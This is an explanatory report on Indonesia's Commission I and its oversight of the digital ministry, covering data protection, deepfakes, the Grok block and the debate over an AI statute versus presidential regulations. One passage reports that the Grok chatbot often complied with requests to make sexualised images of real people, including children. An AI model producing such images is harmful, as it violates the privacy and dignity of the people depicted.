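# Indonesia's House Commission I, its oversight of the digital ministry, and the push for an AI law

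## How Commission I oversees the digital ministry

Commission I (Komisi I) is the committee of Indonesia's House of Representatives (DPR) that deals with defence, foreign affairs, and communication and information. The ministries it oversees include the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi), which supervises online platforms, manages the radio spectrum and drafts government rules on artificial intelligence. Indonesia has no statute devoted to AI. The ministry has prepared presidential regulations, which the president can issue without a DPR vote, while some legislators want a law that the DPR would help write. In November 2026 Commission I proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme.

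By then the commission had been overseeing the same minister for two years, with powers that are broad on paper and carry few penalties.

### Remit, members and leaders

The DPR splits its work among permanent commissions and gives each a list of "partners", the ministries and agencies that it questions and whose budgets it reviews. According to ANTARA's *Komisi I* (2024), a report by the state news agency, Commission I's partners include the foreign and defence ministries, Komdigi, the armed forces, the State Intelligence Agency, the National Cyber and Crypto Agency, the Maritime Security Agency, and two national security bodies (the National Resilience Institute and the National Resilience Council). Its media partners are the Press Council, the Broadcasting Commission (KPI), the Information Commission (KIP) and the Film Censorship Institute. The legislators who question the digital minister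 about online content therefore also oversee defence and foreign affairs, which compete with digital policy for their time.

The commission has 44 members from eight party groups, down from 49 in the term that ended in 2024. Each group nominates its own members and can replace them.

A chair and up to four deputies from different parties lead the commission. On 22 October 2024, members chose Utut Adianto of the PDI-P as chair (DPR RI, 2024). The deputies were Dave Laksono of Golkar, Budisatrio Djiwandono of Gerindra, Ahmad Heryawan of the Islamic party PKS, and Anton Sukartono Suratto of the Democrats. Each party keeps its post for five years but can change who holds it. PKS had done so by July 2025, when a bulletin named its legislator Sukamta as deputy chair (DPR RI, 2025). Laksono still held his post in June 2026, when he gave a talk on state institutions and geopolitical shocks, *Kesiapan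 Lembaga Negara dalam Menghadapi Gejolak Geopolitik dan Geoekonomi Global* (2026).

### From Kominfo to Komdigi

The ministry was called the Ministry of Communication and Informatics, or Kominfo, until President Prabowo Subianto took office in October 2024 and renamed it. Its current legal basis is Presidential Regulation 174 of 2024, which the ministry, also abbreviated Kemkomdigi, cites at the start of its own regulations (Kemkomdigi, 2026).

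The digital minister, Meutya Hafid, is a Golkar politician who chaired Commission I, which now oversees her ministry, from 2019 to 2024. DPR RI's *Risalah Rapat Kerja Komisi I dengan Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika Republik Indonesia* (2024), the full minutes of a meeting with her predecessor, Budi Arie Setiadi, on 10 September 2024, still lists her first among the commission's leaders attending. Less than eight weeks later, the Cabinet Secretariat published her press statement as minister, *Keterangan Pers Menteri Komunikasi dan Digital Meutya Hafid, Jakarta, Jumat (1/11)* (2024). She was still in office in late November 2026, when she urged diplomats to secure digital investment, according to Republika's *Menkomdigi Dorong Diplomat Kawal Investasi Digital untuk Kemandirian Teknologi RI* (2026). Her two deputies, Nezar Patria and Angga Raka Prabowo, had already served at Kominfo.

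She knows from experience what the commission can press a minister on. She also shares a party with Laksono, who sat with her on the commission and now often presides when she appears before it. These ties make the two sides less separate than their formal roles suggest, though they are not evidence that the commission goes easy on her.

### What each tool can compel

The DPR's rules of procedure, which date from 2020 and were amended in 2025, give every commission the work of writing laws, overseeing the government, and reviewing budgets. A hearing summary by DPR RI (2026) shows that another commission was still working under these rules in June 2026.

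The commission exercises oversight mainly through working meetings (*rapat kerja*, or *raker*) with a minister. The invitation goes out about five days ahead with the topics or questions, and the ministry must submit its answers or explanations two days before the meeting. Members may also send written questions, and the ministry must bring written replies. If it brings none, the member's remedy is to ask again at the meeting.

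To get details, the commission can hold a hearing (*rapat dengar pendapat*) with officials of the highest civil service rank. It can also hold a public hearing (RDPU) with experts, companies or citizens' groups, and outsiders may request one. Public hearings inform bills as well as oversight. For example, when the commission was revising the broadcasting law, it heard from the heads of local public broadcasters and of a community radio network, according to DPR RI's summary of the session.

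That session belonged to a working committee (*panja*), a temporary group that the commission forms for one bill or inquiry. It may contain at most half the commission's members, so 22 at present, and one of the commission's leaders heads it. It can hold hearings and public hearings, but it answers to the full commission, which decides what to do with its findings. The commission has also formed a working committee on digital policy, called the Digital Space working committee.

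A working meeting carries more weight than a hearing because of its written conclusions. The chair must state the meeting's decisions or conclusions before closing it, and under the rules these conclusions bind both the DPR and the government, which must carry them out. This rule applies only to working meetings, but the commission can still issue recommendations from a hearing to officials, companies or citizens, who have a duty to follow them up.

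Commission I's oversight is weakest in enforcement. The statute on the DPR used to specify what the House could do to officials who ignored a commission's conclusions. A 2014 amendment deleted those paragraphs but kept the officials' duty to follow the conclusions. In 2018 the House gave itself the power to have police bring in people who ignored its summonses. Petitioners challenged the provisions in a case that DPR RI (2018) summarised, and the Constitutional Court struck the power down that June.

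A February 2025 rule change, in the draft put to the plenary, lets the House periodically evaluate officials whose appointment it has approved, with binding results. This does not cover ministers, because the president appoints them without the House's approval. The House as a whole can demand an explanation from the government or open a formal inquiry, but a commission cannot do either alone. If a minister agrees to a conclusion and then does nothing, Commission I can call the minister back, publicise the failure, or raise it during budget discussions.

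The budget is the commission's strongest means of oversight, though it shares this power with the DPR's Budget Body (Banggar). Each year the commission discusses the ministry's draft work plan and budget, proposes changes, and sends the result to Banggar, which reconciles the proposals of all the commissions. Once the figures come back, the commission sets the ministry's allocation for each programme. After the year ends, it reviews the ministry's accounts and any findings by the state auditor. On 16 July 2026, for instance, the ministry presented its 2025 performance and accounts to the commission, according to the news site Okezone (2026).

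### The 2026 budget behind closed doors

Komdigi went through the first and last stages of that process at two meetings in September 2025. On 2 September the commission discussed the ministry's plan and budget for 2026. Twenty-five of the 44 members attended, from all eight party groups (DPR RI, 2025). Nezar Patria attended in place of Meutya Hafid, alongside Angga Raka Prabowo and the heads of the KPI, the KIP and the Press Council. Utut Adianto opened the session, and Laksono took over as chair.

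Thirteen days later the commission met again to adjust the ministry's budget to the outcome in the Budget Body. This time the minister came, with Nezar Patria and the same three agency heads. Laksono presided and 24 members attended, according to DPR RI (2025). Both sessions had a quorum of members and party groups.

The meeting's decisions are not public. Both official summaries have only the words *rapat tertutup* ("closed meeting") where the conclusions would normally appear. The commission may still have reached conclusions, because the chair has a duty to state them, but the summaries don't show how much money it approved, what it cut or added, or whether it attached conditions.

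Much more was published about the equivalent meeting a year earlier. On 10 September 2024 the commission settled Kominfo's 2025 budget in open session, and DPR RI (2024) published the conclusions with exact figures. The budget totalled Rp7.73 trillion, about half a billion US dollars at the time. It allocated Rp3.50 trillion to infrastructure, Rp2.17 trillion to management support, Rp1.34 trillion to programmes for the use of information technology, Rp491 billion to spectrum and standards, and Rp231 billion to public communication. The total included a combined Rp140 billion for the KPI, the KIP and the Press Council.

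According to the minutes of that day, Budi Arie Setiadi told the commission that the ministry's budget was 49 per cent below the 2024 figure and asked for another Rp13.27 trillion. His list of underfunded work included personal data protection and the handling of online content. The public has no such list for 2026, so it cannot tell whether the commission discussed money for data protection or AI.

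The session was open to outsiders, but it involved little debate. The Budget Body's letter had arrived the same day, adding Rp10 billion for publicity about the government's nutritious meals programme. The chair, Abdul Kharis Almasyhari, remarked that so small a change hardly needed discussion. Staff put the draft conclusions on a screen, the chair read them out and asked the minister for corrections, and the room agreed. According to the times in the official summary, this took 25 minutes. Only 17 of the 49 members appear on the attendance list. The chair had opened the meeting because enough party groups were present, although the rules also require more than half the members.

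Under the rules, meetings are open by default, but the chair, a member, a party group or the invited side may propose closing one, and those present decide. The two summaries do not record who asked for closure or why. A member of the public may still request the minutes of a closed meeting in writing, if the meeting was not declared secret and the leaders of the DPR or the commission consent.

The commission did not single out Komdigi, as it also discussed the foreign ministry's budget behind closed doors on the same afternoon of 15 September, according to DPR RI (2025). It discussed Komdigi's plans for 2027 in another closed meeting on 10 June 2026, which Okezone (2026) could cover only with photographs and a caption. Some figures do become public in other ways. At a working meeting on 26 January 2026, the minister reported that the ministry had collected about Rp29 trillion in non-tax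 revenue in 2025, 16 per cent above target, according to the news site VOI. But this is the minister's account of her own results, and it does not show what the commission asked of her.

### Who makes which rule

The dispute over AI is largely about which legal instrument to use, because that determines who gets to vote. Indonesian national law has several levels, and the DPR votes only on the first of those listed below.

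| Instrument | Who makes it | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (*undang-undang*, UU) | The DPR and the president, by joint agreement | Binds everyone and ranks above the other instruments here | Law 27 of 2022 on personal data protection |
| Government regulation (*peraturan pemerintah*, PP) | The president | Fills in the details of a statute | Government Regulation 40 of 2006 on development planning |
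| Presidential regulation (Perpres) | The president | Carries out higher rules or organises the work of government | Presidential Regulation 174 of 2024 on Komdigi |
| Ministerial regulation | A minister | Sets binding rules within the ministry's field | Komdigi Regulation 16 of 2025 |
| Circular (*surat edaran*) | A minister | Gives written guidance, with weaker force | Circular 9 of 2023 on AI ethics |

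Each level of regulation depends on the levels above it. The ministry's five-year plan, *Rencana Strategis Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital Tahun 2025-2029* (2025), is a ministerial regulation, and its opening lines cite one article each from a statute, a government regulation and a presidential regulation as its legal basis. Commission I can question the minister about a draft at any of these levels, but it can change the text only if the draft is a statute. It can also propose a statute, though the bill then has to pass through the DPR's Legislation Body (Baleg) and be included in the national legislative programme (Prolegnas).

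Several existing rules already applied to AI, though they were not written for it. In January 2026 Budiman, an analyst in the DPR's research service, reviewed them in a briefing for the commission, *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*. The briefing covers operators' duties under the ministry's circular and under statutes, including the 2008 Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law), which the DPR last amended in 2024. The ITE Law provides the legal basis for controlling digital content and requires operators of electronic systems to keep them reliable and secure. An AI service offered to the public online is such a system, so these duties apply to it whether or not the law mentions AI.

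The 2022 personal data protection law (PDP Law) came out of Commission I while Meutya Hafid chaired it. The law requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal basis, such as consent, and gives people rights to see, correct and delete data about them. People may also object to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, which is the provision most relevant to AI. After a data breach, the organisation responsible must notify the people affected within three days. Administrative fines can reach 2 per cent of annual revenue, and the law sets prison terms for collecting, disclosing or using other people's data unlawfully. The law leaves it to the president to establish the enforcement agency. Organisations had two years to comply, until October 2024.

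Only Circular 9 of 2023 was specifically about AI. Kominfo issued it as ethical guidance for developers and users of AI, and Budiman lists accountability, transparency, fairness, security and respect for human rights among its principles. Operators should be open about how they manage data, how automated decisions are made and how they reduce risks. He calls these obligations, which overstates the circular's legal force, because it cannot create penalties of its own. An operator that ignored it would face sanctions only if the same conduct also broke the ITE Law, the PDP Law or another binding rule.

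## What legislators demanded on deepfakes, AI content and personal data

Members of Commission I have usually called for action on AI or personal data through journalists. A minister can ignore a quote in the press but has to answer questions in a working meeting.

### The missing data protection agency

On 28 February 2025 Oleh Soleh, a member of the commission, told reporters that the government should set up the agency that the PDP Law requires. The law was by then more than two years old. According to VOI's *Commission I Of The DPR Urges The Government*, he also complained that the law's protections were working poorly because the government had not issued the implementing rules. He linked the demand to AI, which he blamed for many data breaches. He wanted the agency to supervise the use of personal data, teach people their rights and make sure AI is ethical and lawful.

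A data protection agency could not handle that last task. The PDP Law applies to AI systems when they process data about identifiable people. A fake video of a flood may contain no personal data, and the agency would then have no authority over it.

Some of his evidence also predated the law, which dates from October 2022. He cited figures for the third quarter of that year, when 12.7 million Indonesian accounts leaked and the country ranked third in the world for leaks. These figures help explain why Indonesia wanted the law, but they can't show how well it works without an agency.

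His other example was the cyberattack of 20 June 2024, which the commission had already taken up formally. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, had hit the temporary national data centre and disrupted public services. A week later the commission met Budi Arie Setiadi, then the minister, and the head of the National Cyber and Crypto Agency. In its conclusions, as summarised by DPR RI (2024), the commission called for continuous evaluation of security protocols and for a crisis centre to serve as a helpdesk and give regular updates on the recovery. It also undertook to schedule a follow-up meeting soon. Meutya Hafid, who signed the conclusions as chair, was the responsible minister when Oleh Soleh made his demand to the government eight months later.

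On 4 February 2026, Alexander Sabar, the ministry's director general for digital space supervision, gave the commission a detailed account of the delay. He said the presidential regulation creating the agency had been in preparation from late 2022 to 2024, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026). The draft then went to the ministry for administrative reform, which had to ask the president for permission to proceed and received it on 4 March 2025. An interministerial committee discussed the text until September, and in October the Ministry of Law began checking it against other legislation. That check was still going on when Alexander spoke.

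The president's permission came four days after Oleh Soleh's appeal, apparently by coincidence, since officials had been working on the draft for more than two years. Syamsu Rizal, a commission member from the Islamic-based party PKB, was still asking for the agency in September 2025.

The new authority's independence was a separate question, because the ministry has been supervising data protection in the meantime. The 2024 attack showed the problem with that arrangement, since Kominfo was responsible for the data centre and a regulator inside the ministry would have had to investigate its own ministry. In July 2026, Deputy Minister Nezar Patria said the new authority would not operate under Komdigi, according to Liputan6's *Pemerintah Siapkan Lembaga Independen Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2026).

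In October 2026, reports emerged that someone had leaked the minister's own personal data and was selling it. Dave Laksono, the commission's deputy chair, asked the government to investigate the allegation thoroughly (Utama, 2026, *Data Pribadi Menkomdigi Diduga Bocor dan Diperjualbelikan, DPR*).

By 4 November 2026 the draft was in its final stage and had gone to the president through the State Secretariat, according to Muchtarul Huda, a director at the ministry, who spoke to ANTARA in remarks carried by Harian Jogja. He added that the ministry had prepared a task force to continue supervision during the handover. The ministry had aimed to complete the agency in 2026. Two years after organisations had to start complying with the law, the agency still existed only as a draft. Muchtarul's reported remarks did not cover the rest of the implementing rules, which were the other half of Oleh Soleh's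 complaint.

The commission did obtain a dated, step-by-step explanation. Nothing in that timeline suggests that its members' appeals made the process any faster.

### Tools to recognise AI content

There is little evidence that the commission questioned Kominfo about AI or deepfakes in 2023 and 2024. The minutes of the September 2024 budget session, published by DPR RI, mention neither, but the session was short and members may have asked about them at others. The demands that are easy to document date from 2025 onwards.

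The ministry acted on AI content before legislators did. In a statement reported on 11 September 2025, Nezar Patria asked digital platforms to offer a feature that lets users check whether content was made by AI. He argued that the platforms already had the computing power and algorithms, and that companies such as Meta and Google could make checking part of their standard service.

Two days later, Syamsu Rizal told reporters that he fully supported the request and that Commission I would take it up in meetings with the relevant ministries, according to VOI's *Commission I Of The House Of Representatives Will Explore Komdigi's Proposal*. He wanted strong rules, cooperation among the government, the DPR and the platforms, and more digital literacy education.

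The ministry's Nezar Patria described a tool for people who already doubt what they are looking at. Syamsu Rizal also spoke of features that mark AI-made content, which would warn people who had no suspicion. Such labels would help more people, but platforms would have to identify AI content reliably before anyone asks.

Nezar Patria stressed the urgency of the problem by saying that deepfake content had grown by at least 550 percent in five years. He attributed the number to Sensity AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, and said he thought the true figure was much higher. Neither VOI's *Deepfake Rises 550 Percent, Komdigi Asks Platforms To Present AI Content* nor its report on Syamsu Rizal cites a study, a starting count or a method. An increase of 550 percent means six and a half times as many, but it is unclear whether the figure covers videos, images or both, or whether it refers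 to Indonesia or the world. Better detection could also account for part of the rise. The figure supports little more than the claim that deepfakes have become more common.

Indonesian data exist on a much smaller scale. Desyana and Nasution (2025) collected alleged AI incidents from online news and social media for *Pemantauan Media 2025*, a monitoring report for the digital rights group EngageMedia. Incidents involving generative AI, a category that includes deepfakes, rose from 10 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Incidents of all kinds rose from 22 to 74. The counts include only incidents that victims or journalists made public, so heavier reporting may explain some of the growth. The researchers also say that cases are hard to find because people use different words for AI, and that companies and agencies often don't disclose which technology they use.

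The cases they describe suggest that a checking tool would be of limited help. Police arrested one fraudster who had used deepfake videos of President Prabowo and the then finance minister, Sri Mulyani, to advertise nonexistent government aid. Viewers who doubted the videos could have checked them, but the scheme relied on people who believed what they saw. The tool would help victims of fake sexual images even less, because proving that an image is fake does not stop people from sharing it.

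VOI's two reports do not mention any platform agreeing to the request. The commission met the ministry on 15 September 2025, two days after Syamsu Rizal's promise, but this was the closed session on the 2026 budget. It is not public whether anyone mentioned AI content at that meeting.

### Organised disinformation and Regulation 71

At a working meeting, Sukamta, the deputy chair from PKS, pressed the minister directly about "buzzers", the Indonesian term for people who push political messages online, often for pay. VOI gives the date as Monday 8 December without a year, but only 2025 fits, because 8 December fell on a Sunday in 2024 and Sukamta was a deputy chair by mid-2025.

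He argued that a buzzer industry was mass-producing hate, hoaxes and disinformation, and that this was a matter of the political economy of the media as well as of ethics. He wanted stronger regulation and closer cooperation between institutions. Meutya Hafid replied that many other governments also worried about disinformation, according to VOI's *DPR Urges Buzzer Handling, Komdigi*, but this did little to answer a question about an Indonesian industry.

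Alexander Sabar gave more detail. The ministry checks content daily with the cyber agency, the police, the armed forces' cyber unit and the coordinating ministry for political and security affairs. He said it follows international human rights principles, tries to avoid excessive blocking, and asks the relevant ministry or institution for a recommendation before requesting a removal or block. He also admitted that the ministry's new system can work at the level of internet addresses, domains and public social media but cannot detect patterns of misinformation automatically. Staff still have to analyse the narratives by hand.

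He then asked for a revision of Government Regulation 71 of 2019, which governs electronic systems and transactions, to match the 2024 amendment of the ITE Law. He said platforms now check the ministry's removal requests against their own community guidelines for a matching prohibition. The revision would make the state less dependent on the platforms' goodwill.

This would give the ministry more power over individual posts but would do little about the industry that Sukamta described. Removing a post does not reveal who paid for it, and a paid network can post again. A platform's guidelines are a poor substitute for law, but they act as a check on a government that wants criticism removed, so a revision that took away this check would need another safeguard.

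The commission would have no vote on the revised regulation. VOI's account includes neither a deadline from Alexander for the regulation nor the meeting's binding conclusions.

Imron Amin, another commission member, also addressed misinformation on 6 March 2026 and went further than Sukamta. He said that people could no longer easily tell AI content from human work and that AI could cause problems without good rules. He also said that Indonesia should consider following some other countries in regulating influencers who talk about law or economics without any background in the subject (DPR RI, 2026).

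Such a rule would cover a lot of speech that has nothing to do with AI, and someone would have to decide who is qualified to discuss the economy. Imron was visiting a regional military command in Lampung with the commission during a recess, so he did not have to defend the idea against questions from the ministry.

### The Grok block

In December Alexander complained that the ministry depended on platforms to remove individual items. The ministry doesn't need their cooperation to block an entire service, and it blocked one a month later.

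Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the built-in AI chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in real photographs. *Mengapa Pemerintah RI Menilai Grok Elon Musk Bermasalah?*, an explainer in the newspaper Kompas (Mediana, 2026), reports that on 2 January Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok put people in bikinis. Most of the people targeted were young women and some were children, and Grok often complied.

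The ministry responded publicly on 7 January, when Alexander Sabar said that Grok had no specific safeguards against making pornographic content from people's private photos, and that this risked serious violations of citizens' privacy and image rights. The ministry also warned that X and Grok could face administrative sanctions, up to loss of access, if they did not comply with Indonesian rules.

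In his own statement on 8 January, Syamsu Rizal said the ministry should block both Grok and X if they could not control their systems. VOI's *Commission I of the DPR encourages Komdigi to block Grok AI* reports that the ministry had already issued its warning, so he was urging it to carry out that threat and, if necessary, extend it to a whole social network.

X had begun to restrict the feature by then. Users now needed a paid subscription to edit a photo by mentioning Grok in a reply, but the function was still available through an "Edit image" button and in the separate Grok app.

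On Saturday 10 January Meutya Hafid announced that the ministry had temporarily blocked Grok to protect women, children and the wider public from fake pornography. She also demanded an explanation from X, which stayed online. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Malaysia followed a day later.

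The ministry relied on Article 9 of Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which obliges private operators of electronic systems to keep their systems from containing, facilitating or spreading prohibited information. Kominfo had written it long before Grok existed. The ministry therefore needed neither an AI law nor the commission's consent to block a major AI product within days of its first public warning.

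The commission probably contributed little to the block. Syamsu Rizal's call came two days before it, but after the ministry's own warning, and the ministry did not do what he asked regarding X. He was also speaking for himself, since the commission neither met nor issued a written conclusion before the decision. According to Mediana, the minister justified the block by citing the harm to victims and the ministry's own powers. Support from a PKB legislator may have made the block politically easier, but there is no sign that it caused the decision.

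Nurul Arifin, a commission member from Golkar, the minister's own party, gave the clearest endorsement of the block on Grok, calling it proportionate on 12 January. She asked X to explain itself openly and the government to update its rules faster, so that Indonesia would not always be reacting, according to VOI's *Nurul Arifin Supports Cutting Off Grok Access*.

The DPR's research service also advised the commission on the case. Its analyst Desty Bulandari covered Grok in a briefing for the week of 5 to 11 January, which DPR RI published. The briefing already describes the block, so it could not have influenced the decision. Bulandari advised the commission to press the ministry on whether platforms' moderation works and whether they meet their legal duties, and suggested pushing the ministry to make better use of its digital literacy budget. She also suggested that the Digital Space working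 committee, which the commission was then planning for 2026, could evaluate the protection of digital rights and draft recommendations.

Her briefing lists four laws that prosecutors could already use against people who make such images: the ITE Law, the PDP Law, the 2022 law on sexual violence and the new Criminal Code, which had come into force on 2 January. A lack of offences was therefore not the main difficulty. Desyana and Nasution, who had documented eight cases of AI-made intimate images between 2022 and 2024, found that the courts had yet to apply the existing rules successfully. Blocking the service also did not settle who should be held responsible. Wahyudi Djafar of the policy group Raksha Initiatives asked in Kompas whether it should be Grok, X or the user who typed the request.

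The ministry summoned X on 13 January, and the company promised that Grok would not produce pornographic content, according to *X Commits to Prevent Grok AI From Generating Pornographic Content* (2026) on Polri's, the national police's, news site. But the block stayed in place for more than two weeks afterward. Meutya Hafid appeared before Commission I for a working meeting during that period, on 26 January. VOI's *PNBP Komdigi 2025 Reaches Rp29 Trillion, Exceeds Target 116 Percent* covers only her revenue and spending figures, so it does not show whether anyone asked her about Grok.

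After X Corp sent the minister a letter with written commitments, the ministry announced on 1 February that it would restore access to Grok under conditions. Digital Policy Alert's *Indonesia* (2026) confirms the date. The Jakarta Post wrote that day that Indonesia was letting Grok resume, but ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reported only that the ministry had "begun processing" the restoration, so some users may have regained access after that date.

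The letter listed stronger technical protection, limits on certain features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for responding to incidents. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok* describes these measures only in general terms, without the details an outsider would need to check them. This falls short of the openness Nurul Arifin had asked for. Alexander Sabar said the ministry would verify and keep testing the measures itself, and would cut access again if violations continued. Three days after the announcement, he explained the timetable for the data protection agency to Commission I, which gave members a chance to ask him how the ministry would run those tests.

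## A statute or a presidential regulation

Komdigi blocked Grok under a ministerial regulation from 2020, so it can already act against an AI service that causes harm. It has fewer ways to make companies or agencies take precautions beforehand, such as assessing a system's risks. The ministry wants to fill this gap with two presidential regulations. Some legislators and outside experts prefer a statute.

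### What the two drafts contain

One draft sets out the national AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029 and the other covers AI ethics, according to Nandini's *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, a ministry legal drafter's written answers to a student. Some news reports, including VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (2025), describe the ethics draft as a regulation on safety and security. They almost certainly mean the same text, since Nandini writes that the ethics draft would promote ethical AI through safety and security measures.

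The roadmap updates a national AI strategy for 2020 to 2045, which the government wrote before generative AI became widely used. Its priorities include governance, talent, infrastructure, data and research, according to the OECD's database entry on the *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026).

Article 9 of the draft would create a coordination task force under the digital minister, with members from ministries, universities, associations and civil society. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, write that the task force would monitor how the roadmap is working and try to keep agencies' rules from overlapping. The draft also provides for a Sovereign AI Fund, which the state investment agency Danantara would run with the investment ministry. Investors in strategic projects would have to include plans to develop local talent. A fast-track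 programme would apply AI to food price forecasts, tuberculosis screening and hoax detection.

The presidential regulation can't replace today's scattered rules with a single legal basis, as Fitrianggraeni and Putri say it would, because the ITE Law and the PDP Law rank above it. Budiman said more accurately in the January 2026 briefing for Commission I that the roadmap would ensure that existing statutes are applied consistently, without replacing them.

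In October 2025, minister Meutya Hafid said that ministries and agencies would have to write their own AI guidelines once the roadmap was out, and that later sector rules would cover enforcement (Juwita, 2025, *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*). She advised government bodies not to use AI until they had such rules.

The ethics draft comes closer to regulating companies. It sorts AI systems by risk, an approach Indonesia took from the European Union's AI Act, and makes developers, companies, individual users and public bodies responsible for assessing and reducing risks. But *Consolidation Without Completion* (Noer and Putra, 2026) explains that the draft relies more on self-assessment and voluntary compliance than the EU law does. A company that misjudged or hid its risks might therefore face no outside check.

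The ministry presents this light touch as a strength. In June 2026 Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, its director general for digital ecosystems, called the rules an "enabler" rather than a matter of compliance, according to Harian Jogja's *Regulasi AI Disiapkan, Pemerintah Dorong Produktivitas Digital RI* (2026). He said that about 80 per cent of Indonesians had used AI, but that its contribution to productivity was only about 13 per cent. He attributed both figures to unnamed research, and it is unclear what the second one measures.

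### Missed deadlines

The ministry originally planned to release the roadmap by mid-2025. On 21 July, Nezar Patria insisted that the work was on schedule, although the draft still had to go through a public test in August, according to VOI's *Komdigi Calls To Conduct Public Test Roadmap AI In August*.

On 7 August he said that both drafts were complete and that he hoped to finish the process by the end of September. He told reporters that seven working groups had held about 21 meetings in almost six weeks, some with 300 to 350 people (VOI, *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed*). The ministry then extended the public consultation to 29 August but kept its September target, according to VOI's *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations* (2025).

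By late October the target had moved to early 2026. The draft roadmap was with the State Secretariat, and the Ministry of Law was checking it against other legislation. The government had consulted the public on a white paper, but Juwita reported that it had not yet published the draft regulation.

Neither draft was signed in early 2026. On 11 June Meutya Hafid said that the ministry was still consulting several US companies and adjusting the draft to balance innovation with public protection, Harian Jogja reported. Later that month, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reported that the ministry had submitted both drafts to the State Secretariat and that US technology companies were putting pressure on the government. The roadmap had apparently reached the State Secretariat in 2025, been sent back for changes and then been resubmitted.

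Noer and Putra, fellows at Universitas Gadjah Mada's Center for Digital Society, blamed slow coordination between ministries and long consultations. In July 2026 they expected both regulations by the end of the year if nothing else went wrong. The government was still preparing the rules a week later, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026), and on 20 October, according to Liputan6's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026). When Commission I proposed its AI bill in mid-November, Dave Laksono said that Indonesia still had no dedicated AI rules, according to Putra's *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (2026).

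By early December 2026, there was no sign that the president had signed either regulation. The white paper covered 2025 to 2029. The draft regulation covers 2026 to 2029, and most of its first year has already passed.

### Speed, revision and coordination

The most obvious argument for a presidential regulation is speed, because the president can issue one without a vote in the DPR. The ministry used the same reasoning for its 2023 circular on AI ethics. Nandini explains that the circular filled a gap while officials prepared binding rules, which take longer. Nezar Patria later said the government would follow the circular with a presidential regulation that could apply in all institutions, according to VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*.

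The ministry's record weakens this argument. The roadmap is more than a year late, and the DPR did not cause the delay. A statute would probably take even longer, because the government and eight party groups would have to agree on it and it would then need implementing rules. But the DPR can work on a statute while the president's regulations are pending.

Regulations are also easier to revise. The government wrote both drafts in 2025, and Noer and Putra argue that the drafts already leave gaps around AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. They want the rules reviewed every two or three years, without a full legislative process each time. A statute could allow for this by setting the main duties and leaving technical details to regulations. The PDP Law took that route, but officials were still drafting some of its implementing rules in August 2026, alongside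 a cybersecurity bill, according to MLex's *Indonesia advances cybersecurity bill, data protection implementing rules* (2026).

Easy revision also lets the government loosen a rule quickly, which is a risk when companies are lobbying. The ministry was adjusting the draft while it consulted US companies. Companies would lobby over a bill too, but DPR meetings are open by default, so outsiders would have a better chance of seeing who asked for which change.

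The argument from coordination is stronger. Budiman warns that without a roadmap, each sector could develop incompatible AI systems under different standards and ethical rules. The president can instruct ministries to prevent this without a statute. That power matters because the government is itself about to become a large user of AI. According to Noer and Putra, it plans to use AI to design menus for the free meals programme, monitor kitchen hygiene and decide which poor households qualify for cash transfers. They point to Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system sent people wrong demands to repay welfare money. A presidential regulation could require a human check before an agency stops someone's benefits.

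Coordination works only where laws already exist. Budiman notes that the 2014 copyright law does not explicitly settle who owns, or is responsible for, works that AI produces. A presidential regulation cannot change that law. A third option is to amend existing statutes one at a time, as Indonesia is doing with the copyright law to cover AI training data and AI-assisted works. But when the student asked whether the ministry would revise the ITE Law for AI or push for a new law, Nandini said there was no plan to revise the ITE Law and pointed to the two draft regulations.

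### What a statute could add

Heru Sutadi, head of the Indonesian ICT Institute, told Juwita that Indonesia should ideally have a dedicated AI law. The presidential regulation will contain no penalties, so he thinks the authorities can punish AI misuse only under existing laws such as the ITE Law and the PDP Law. The reason, according to Juwita, is that only laws can impose legal sanctions.

Law 12 of 2011, which governs lawmaking, allows criminal penalties only in statutes and regional regulations, so a presidential regulation on AI could not include them. Local assemblies pass regional regulations together with governors, regents or mayors, which means a city could attach a minor criminal penalty to a local rule. The principle is that elected representatives should agree before the state makes something a crime.

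A regulation can impose administrative sanctions if they have a basis in a statute. The Grok block, for example, needed only a ministerial regulation. The ITE Law provides a basis for sanctions involving online content and electronic systems, so the president could probably attach warnings or loss of access to AI duties that fall under that law. A new type of sanction, or a duty with no basis in any statute, would be open to legal challenge.

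Hammam Riza, who chairs the AI industry and research body KORIKA, advises against rushing into a binding law with new sanctions. At a KORIKA event in September 2025, he said the government should use existing rules first so that regulation does not burden innovation, according to VOI. KORIKA helped draft the presidential regulations, so he was partly defending his own organization's work.

He has a good case on criminal law. New offences would do little about fake sexual images, since the difficulty so far has been getting courts to apply the existing ones. His advice is less convincing for companies, because laws that punish users after the fact do not require developers to test their products or report failures.

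EngageMedia, for example, had to count AI incidents from news stories and social media. A duty to report serious incidents would produce better data and warn other users. The PDP Law already requires reports of data breaches, but it would not cover an AI system that gave dangerous medical advice without exposing anyone's data. The president could order government agencies to report such failures, but the government would need a statute to require every private developer to report them and to fine those that don't.

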